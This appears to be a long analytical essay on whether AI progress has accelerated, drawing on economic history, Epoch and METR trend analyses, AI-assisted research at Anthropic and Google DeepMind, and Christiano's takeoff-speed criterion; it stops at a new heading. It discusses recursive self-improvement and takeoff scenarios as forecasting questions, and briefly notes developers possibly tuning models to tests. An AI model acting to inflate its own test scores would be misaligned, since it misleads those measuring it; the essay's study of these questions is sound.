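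Steam-powered factories ran on one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. At first many owners kept the shafts and replaced the engine with electric motors, either one for the whole works or one for each group of machines. The gains were modest, and an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, the factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the saving in energy mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

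David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few successful firms cannot explain the surge. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80% in the same decade. Changes in the labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour efficiently.

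Economists were slow to establish even this abrupt break. David and Wright quote Solomon Fabricant, who called it a distinct change in trend and one of the most interesting facts in the data. But Fabricant was introducing a study that John Kendrick published in 1961, more than thirty years after the surge.

Computers went through a similar delay. In his book review *We'd Better Watch Out*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) criticised two writers for announcing a revolution in manufacturing while excusing themselves from showing any effect on productivity. He observed that everyone felt there had been a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. This is nearly the reverse of Kelly's campfire, since people were sure of the change before economists could measure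 it.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews one explanation, that computers were not everywhere in economic terms because they were a small share of the capital stock. David's explanation was delay, and events soon supported it. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and then by about 3% a year for the next decade. People can also cite delay to excuse a technology that will never deliver, but David's account can be checked because it names the intermediate step. An observer in 1900 could have counted the motors and looked at how factories used them.

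### How often does technology really jump?

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden breaks in the technologies themselves. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives well ahead of the earlier trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, a hundred years of progress has arrived in five, and the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted anything over ten years as substantial and anything of at least a hundred as large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it.

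Among 38 trends, the group found 88 substantial discontinuities, caused by 63 events. Only ten events produced one that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BCE (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 (size of ships)
- the first transatlantic telegraph, 1858, and the second, 1866 (speed of messages)
- the Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed of crossing)
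- the George Washington Bridge, 1931 (length of span)
- nuclear weapons, 1945 (power of explosives by weight)
- the intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed of delivering a weapon)
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 (operating temperature)

About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. The group chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so this share is closer to an upper bound than an average. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, judged 12 of 50 technologies to be big discontinuities.

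People readily recognised some earlier transformations at the time. New Yorkers held a parade for the 1858 transatlantic telegraph, although the cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. In 1945, people began to speak of an atomic age within days of Hiroshima. The bomb represented some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the nearly free electricity that enthusiasts soon promised did not follow.

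The printing press is not on the list because the records are too sparse to show a clear jump. After it arrived, the doubling time for the number of books in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Penicillin is missing too, because deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly. A transformation can therefore begin without a conspicuous jump, which makes such jumps a poor guide to historical importance.

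The count also depends on the shape researchers expect a trend to have. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

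Jumps may still be useful as warnings. Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Katja Grace, who led the research, describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an observer who sees a jump has reason to look for faster growth afterwards, though the *Great Eastern* shows that faster growth may not follow.

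### Would a faster transition be easier to see?

Machine-breakers, essayists and people who cheered a cable all noticed what was happening to a trade, a town or a particular machine. A lasting change in the growth of a whole economy took much longer to establish, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose the growth rate rises by Δ percentage points, while harvests, wars and other shocks move each year's growth up or down by a typical amount σ. The error in an average over n years is about σ/√n. To be reasonably sure that the rate has changed, an observer needs Δ to be at least twice that error, which gives

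n = (2σ/Δ)².

If annual growth in eighteenth-century Britain had a standard deviation (σ) of 4 percentage points, then a rise in growth from 0.7% to 1.4% would have taken about 130 years to confirm, even with perfect records. The larger rise that Deane and Cole estimated, to 2.1%, would have taken 33 years. If growth jumped from 3% to 30%, one year of figures would be enough.

A transition within a few years would also be easier to recognise because the same people would remember life before and after it, whereas in the Industrial Revolution each generation could take the pace it grew up with as normal. A fast transition would also disrupt many trades at once rather than one by one. The Japanese who saw American steam warships enter Edo Bay in 1853 saw the results of decades of gradual Western shipbuilding in a single day, and they understood at once that something important had changed.

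A faster transition would also leave less time to respond. If output doubled every three months, within the range that Hanson considered for the next growth mode, it would be sixteen times as large by the time the first year's figures were complete. That growth would require much shorter delays than those David described, because an economy cannot double in three months while factory owners wait for old factories to wear out. A transition that has to wait for new buildings and habits could look in the productivity figures much as the computer age did to Solow in 1987, and any economic criterion for a singularity would detect it late.

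Observers could not have told from fast growth alone whether the change was permanent. In either 1929 or 2004, an American economist with good data could have pointed to ten years of exceptional productivity growth and predicted that a new era had begun. David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s with starting a high-growth era that lasted into the 1970s, but the computer boom faded almost immediately after 2004.

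## Has AI progress changed pace?

By December 2026 several groups had searched AI models' test scores for a change of pace. Most found one, but they disagreed about its size, date and cause. Researchers get new data every few weeks, as developers release models and testers score each one. Economic historians, by contrast, needed centuries of records to date a change in Britain's growth, and they still disagree about it.

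### Telling a change of slope from noise

Suppose y is a model's score on a capability index and t is its release date. If progress is steady, the scores scatter around a straight line, y = a + bt. The simplest rival lets the slope change once, at a breakpoint s:

y = a + bt before s, and y = a + bt + c(t − s) after s.

The speed-up is then (b + c)/b. This second curve always fits at least as well as the line, because setting c to zero turns it into the line. A better fit is therefore no evidence by itself, and statisticians charge a curve for its extra flexibility. One common charge is the Bayesian information criterion,

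BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of unknowns. The curve with the lower figure wins. With 20 models, the bent line has two more unknowns than the straight one (c and s), so it has to cut the squared misses by about 26% to win.

Another check is to hide the latest data, fit each curve to the rest and see which comes closest to the hidden points. A curve that fits the noise in old data will usually predict new data badly.

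Both checks need time to work. If scores typically differ from the trend by σ points, and n models are spread evenly over T years, the error in the slope is about σ√12/(T√n). If σ is 4 points and the true slope rises from 15 points a year to 30, six models over half a year give an error of about 11 points a year, so the increase could easily be noise. Twelve models over a full year reduce the error to 4 points a year, which is small enough to make the increase clear.

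### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability. The measures were Epoch's existing capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (on which steady exponential growth is a straight line), and two that Epoch built for the study. One of the new measures combined several sets of mathematics problems, and the other used WeirdML V2, a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

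| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can differ between the two kinds of model |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | As above | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
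| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises without limit |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

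For the capability index, Epoch's researchers first hid all data after June 2024. They fitted the eight curves to the remaining data and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. They then added one model to the visible data and did the same again, continuing until no models were left. They had chosen the six-month horizon beforehand, but also tried shorter and longer ones. Because frequent releases can look like fast progress, they repeated the analysis with daily values instead of individual releases.

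On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch suggests that WeirdML showed no speed-up because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up they show may not extend to other kinds of work.

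Epoch could not tell which curve AI progress was following. Its researchers tested their ranking of the curves by dropping one data point at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. On each measure, several curves remained possible. The table uses an invented example to show how similar such curves can be, with all three passing through the same scores in years 0, 2 and 4.

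| Year | One change of slope, in year 2 | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 5 | 76 | 85 | 112 |
| 6 | 96 | 120 | 336 |

The curves stay within six points of one another for the first four years, a difference that a few unusual models could hide. Two years later, one curve has reached 96, while another has reached 336 and will become infinite in eight months. Epoch's data can therefore establish that progress sped up without showing whether the pace rose once and settled or is still rising. Only a pace that is still rising would look like the approach to a singularity.

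The success of the split between reasoning models and other models also does not prove that reasoning caused the change. Epoch notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, and more computing power for each answer, in the same few months.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Also in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessors on the company's own version of Epoch's index. How much this model changed the pace depends on where the breakpoint is placed. Progress was 1.86 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.28 times as fast with the break at Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

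A single jump has this effect even if the underlying pace never changes. Suppose an index always rises by one point a month, except for one jump of six points.

| Time from the breakpoint to the latest model | Points gained | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | 4 times |
| 4.5 months | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 18 | 1.5 times |
| 24 months | 30 | 1.25 times |

The speed-up appears larger when the breakpoint is closer to the jump, and it shrinks as later models are added. If the change in slope were lasting, the speed-up would persist. Nobody could test for this in April because Mythos Preview was then the latest model on the chart.

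*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discussed why the jump might be temporary or smaller than it looked. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus series. If Anthropic spent an unusually large amount on training it, later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to the ones Epoch runs, which would inflate its scores on those internal tests. Ramez Naam tried to correct for this by converting the Mythos score to the public scale with the help of a Claude model.

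### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The later models that could settle the question existed by the autumn, but some were available only inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and use of AI, and took no payment. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

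METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and removed the distortion caused by holding some models back longer than others.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The published interval therefore understates METR's uncertainty.

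Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, so that the scores understate their abilities.

The unreleased models helped to distinguish a single jump in progress from a change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and continued at the same pace before and after. The unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend line, which a single jump cannot explain. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier publications, to 1.9.

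A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart using only the largest class of model available at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. The refitted chart has few points and wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern might be noise. The fits still show that including a jump reduces the change in slope needed to explain the data.

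METR based its overall estimate of a doubled pace on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous. The case for a doubling is therefore stronger than the chart alone only if one trusts METR's judgement.

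### Time horizons kept their pace

METR's other measurements from November conflict on the date of the change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of public models, on mostly software tasks, doubled about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, means a little over threefold, so the pace had almost doubled on a logarithmic scale. The speed-up was not recent, because *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. The later estimate covers more of 2026 and harder tasks, and it shows no further speed-up. This fits a single change around the arrival of reasoning models better than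 a new one in late 2025.

Time horizon estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest second change in pace. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about thirteen months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The interval was this wide because the test had too few long tasks left that the model could fail, and METR responded with new, longer tasks.

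METR also gave the models tasks that have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), retelling a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. The models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results measure performance at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether models are also improving faster at such work. They do show that the time horizon measures only part of what research requires.

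### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a different kind of record. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the record was of pretraining loss. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text. Its loss is

L = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, in this case 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

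Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one breakpoint to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the six months after the break than in the three years before it.

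Standard scaling laws would have predicted the opposite. Under these laws, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the compute used. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, that part shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets smaller.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the user gw offered a mundane explanation that METR had not considered. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. In about March 2026, at the time of the bend, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had unused computing power to catch up with. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should be accepted only if they are better.

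The size of the bend does not count against gw's account. Suppose that a laboratory's research advances by one unit a month, but none of the work from months 24 to 48 reaches a finished model until later. This backlog of 24 units then arrives over the next six months, along with six units of new work. Progress in those six months averages five units a month, ten times the slope of a line fitted to the first 48 months, although the research never changed pace. The ratio is this large because the stall lowers the earlier slope and the backlog raises the later one.

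A sevenfold change in loss doesn't amount to a sevenfold change in ability. Loss is a property of the model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. That 22-point gap is wider than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it does not appear in the loss curve.

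In 2026, OpenAI's loss left its old trend, but Epoch's index and METR's own did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December that offers a possible explanation. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a test can write many thousands of tokens and correct itself along the way. A model that predicts each token better might therefore gain little on the tests if it makes worse use of a long answer. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

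### Who or what caused the change?

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration applied only to October 2026. For late 2025, METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. The main rival explanation starts from a comparison between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the leading score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that this reflected a change in OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it also doubled.

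Each company therefore sped up once. If AI tools had caused Anthropic's change on top of the earlier one, the leading score should now be rising four times as fast as it used to, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change could instead have come from the large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic adopted a year after OpenAI. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to AI assistants, which were not good enough to help much at the time.

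This would also explain why METR's figure dropped to 1.4 when it included other developers, some of whom had sped up earlier. The argument is weaker against evidence from inside the company. METR saw training data and heard researchers describe experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Some of METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so nostalgebraist could not answer them.

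The growth rate of a combined trend can rise even when no company's growth rate does. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which made it look faster than exponential. If one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. That is growth of 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, and the rate will approach tenfold.

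More computing power is another candidate. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its training runs faster than before. Researchers also use computing power for experiments, though, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives this too little weight. Tadepalli uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45.

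If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they will have more ideas to test, and their company will have a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. If labour and computing power grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up, measured in logarithms. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the whole acceleration below half. The formula cannot show how much experimental computing Anthropic added. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, whether AI or the chips caused the result is partly a matter of definition.

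The same choice changes how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra reasons that ability grows through better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is two and a half. If labour and experiments are equally important and experimental computing power stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or about six to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, to allow for improvements becoming harder to find. If experimental computing power rose as much as labour, a threefold gain in each would be enough.

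In informal polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Training aimed at tests could also make measured progress accelerate. Epoch found acceleration on the kinds of task that developers train for, but none on the one test whose conditions they had neglected. The gains are still real, because people pay for programs and proofs. But an index built largely from such tasks can rise faster when developers change what they train for, even if progress over all kinds of work does not speed up.

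### Naam, Google DeepMind and the case against acceleration

Naam argued in September that the public data showed no runaway acceleration. Later evidence leaves much of that argument intact, though METR's strongest evidence against it came from unreleased models, which Naam could not have seen. Epoch's study and METR's time horizons contradict the claim that the pace has not changed since 2023, but a runaway process would keep accelerating by itself. The best-predicting curve in Epoch's study consists of two straight lines, and the time horizon grew at the same exponential rate late in 2026 as in the earlier estimate.

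Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October and found no significant speed-up, although AI by then wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and a larger investment by the organisation.

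On 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His statement does not necessarily contradict the October report. If improvements were getting harder to find, AI could be doing a great deal of the work while only keeping the index rising at its old pace. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October report was based on an index, but Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a published measurement. More frequent releases do not establish that progress is faster, since a company can divide the same progress into smaller releases.

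### Counting discoveries

One way to avoid the problems with test scores is to measure research output. If AI has become much more useful to researchers, they should be making more discoveries. In August, METR's survey *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in trend around January 2026.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. The last column compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

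| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The records list AI as the finder of 15 of the 36 cURL flaws, but of only about 1% of Microsoft's. People may have used AI without recording it, or searched harder by other means because they feared what AI would find. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones. One database recorded 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months, compared with 45% more flaws overall. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so this gap may still close.

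METR's survey found some acceleration in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. Authors posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, against 377 in January, but the number of papers doesn't measure the number of discoveries. AI had helped to solve a total of three problems from several famous lists during the year.

Progress on optimisation records hardly accelerated. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, as it had since 2013. Progress was also no faster for the best solvers for industrial planning problems or the theoretical limit for multiplying large matrices. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a small share of the total. METR called the result somewhat puzzling, since researchers had reported AI breaking records on every optimisation problem they tried.

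This bears on self-improvement because making training cheaper is an optimisation problem. If AI were transforming that work everywhere, the contest should have been one of the first places where it showed. The survey allows for a large exception inside AI companies, which have every reason to keep such discoveries secret. It also suggests that people may have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on AI searches for faster algorithms, so the difference in results may reflect spending as well as ability.

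The findings on mathematics went out of date within four months. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one a year on average, so the rate rose about seventyfold, which is far too large a jump to be noise. Easy refutations don't explain the rise either, because counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

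Even so, solved problems could have risen seventyfold without AI improving any faster than before. Problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades were all beyond AI until about the same time, when many came within reach, much as a steadily improving chess program starts to win match after match. The count also can't keep rising indefinitely, because only 68 problems remain. At 32 every six months, they would run out in about thirteen months, and the count would then have to slow down however fast AI was improving.

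### How long will the faster pace last?

On tasks with checkable answers, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. Three of Epoch's four measures support this, and so do the time horizons. There is good evidence of a further speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025, but some of that evidence is not public, and the cause of the speed-up is disputed. No one knows how long either speed-up will last.

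*METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the cost of training, so developers could increase spending on it much faster than their total budgets. Raising its share from 1% to 50% allows a fiftyfold increase without a larger budget, but the share can then at most double, after which spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget. By November the slowdown had not appeared in the time horizons. dprkay thinks the share is already very high and may not be able to double again.

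Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a narrower conclusion from the same findings. Some economists had argued that faster researchers would be no use without more computing power for experiments, and a doubled pace counts against the strongest form of that view. It leaves open whether a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. Davidson also notes that if AI did not supply the extra research effort behind the acceleration, ordinary effort must have been producing more progress than people thought, which would itself make a feedback loop stronger.

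Scores from more models will help show whether progress has changed pace, but slowly. If Anthropic's pace rose again by as much as METR thinks it already has (about 14 index points a year), outsiders would need most of a year of scores to distinguish the change from noise. By then, at the present doubling time, AI's time horizon would have grown nearly tenfold.

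## Can a line be drawn in advance?

People can choose a criterion in advance and decide what to do once something meets it. If they instead wait for enough scores to prove that progress has changed pace, they will find out late. A smooth curve has no natural place for the line, so people have to choose one, and their choice will always look arbitrary.

### Heaps of sand and speed limits

Philosophers call this difficulty the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BCE. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step a million times leads to the false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. The same reasoning would prove that no singularity can begin, because one more day of progress never seems enough to start it.

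Heaps exist, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Timothy Williamson holds that some exact number of grains makes a heap and that nobody can know which. Kit Fine holds that there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise, and that a statement about heaps is true only if it is true on all of them. On either view, the cases at both ends are clear, but people who know all the facts can still disagree about those in between.

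Lawmakers deal with gradual changes like this by setting a cutoff. People mature gradually, but officials need to know who may vote, so the law sets a minimum age, often 18. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although a model just below that figure is about as risky as one just above it. The exact cutoff is arbitrary only within a reasonable range, since a voting age of 3 or 60 would defeat the purpose.

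The purpose also determines how late a verdict can come. On 1 December 2008, the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. Economic historians can still use a verdict that comes a year late, but it would be useless to a government that wanted to prevent the recession.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

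Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It is weak evidence of fire, because most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is much stronger evidence. He predicted that no event would make it similarly acceptable to respond to the prospect of advanced AI before it arrived. Each achievement would add evidence, but respectable people would go on disagreeing about what it meant. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

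Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a score above 80% on Levesque's common-sense sentences about trophies and suitcases. Models passed 90% in 2019, and nobody treated it as an alarm. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 also fits his prediction, because experts disagreed about what it meant.

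A fire alarm depends on prior agreement, because someone has to install it before the fire and teach people what the noise means. Yudkowsky's argument is about events that have to persuade people without such an agreement, so it leaves room for a criterion written beforehand. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do some specified thing. Nobody then has to argue about whether the feat was impressive. For this to work like an alarm, though, people who distrust one another have to accept the criterion, and the developer must not be able to waive it.

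### Christiano's doubling test

Economic output is an attractive basis for such a criterion because governments already measure it. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano used it to make a dispute about the speed of AI progress precise. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

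An economy that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year on average.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Two invented histories show how the test works. Both start with an output of 100 and end with a one-year doubling.

| Year | Gradual history: growth | Gradual history: output | Abrupt history: growth | Abrupt history: output |
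|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 115 |
| 5 | 40% | 252 | 10% | 126 |
| 6 | 60% | 404 | 30% | 164 |
| 7 | 100% | 807 | 100% | 328 |

In the gradual history, output more than doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, well before the one-year doubling begins. In the abrupt history, output rises by only 55% in the four years before year 7, so the takeoff counts as fast.

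Under this definition, even growth that follows a simple hyperbola towards infinity would count as a slow takeoff. Each doubling on such a curve takes half the time left before the formula reaches infinity. The four-year doubling therefore starts eight years before that point and ends four years before it, and the one-year doubling starts when two years are left.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because AI systems slightly worse than the transformative ones should already be worth a great deal. His test is clear, and a government would find it hard to fake a doubling of the world economy. It is less useful as a warning, because in the abrupt history nobody can be sure of the answer until the year 7 accounts are complete. People would notice something by year 5, since growth of even 10% would be outside all modern experience, but that is only two years before output doubles.

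### Nordhaus's seven tests

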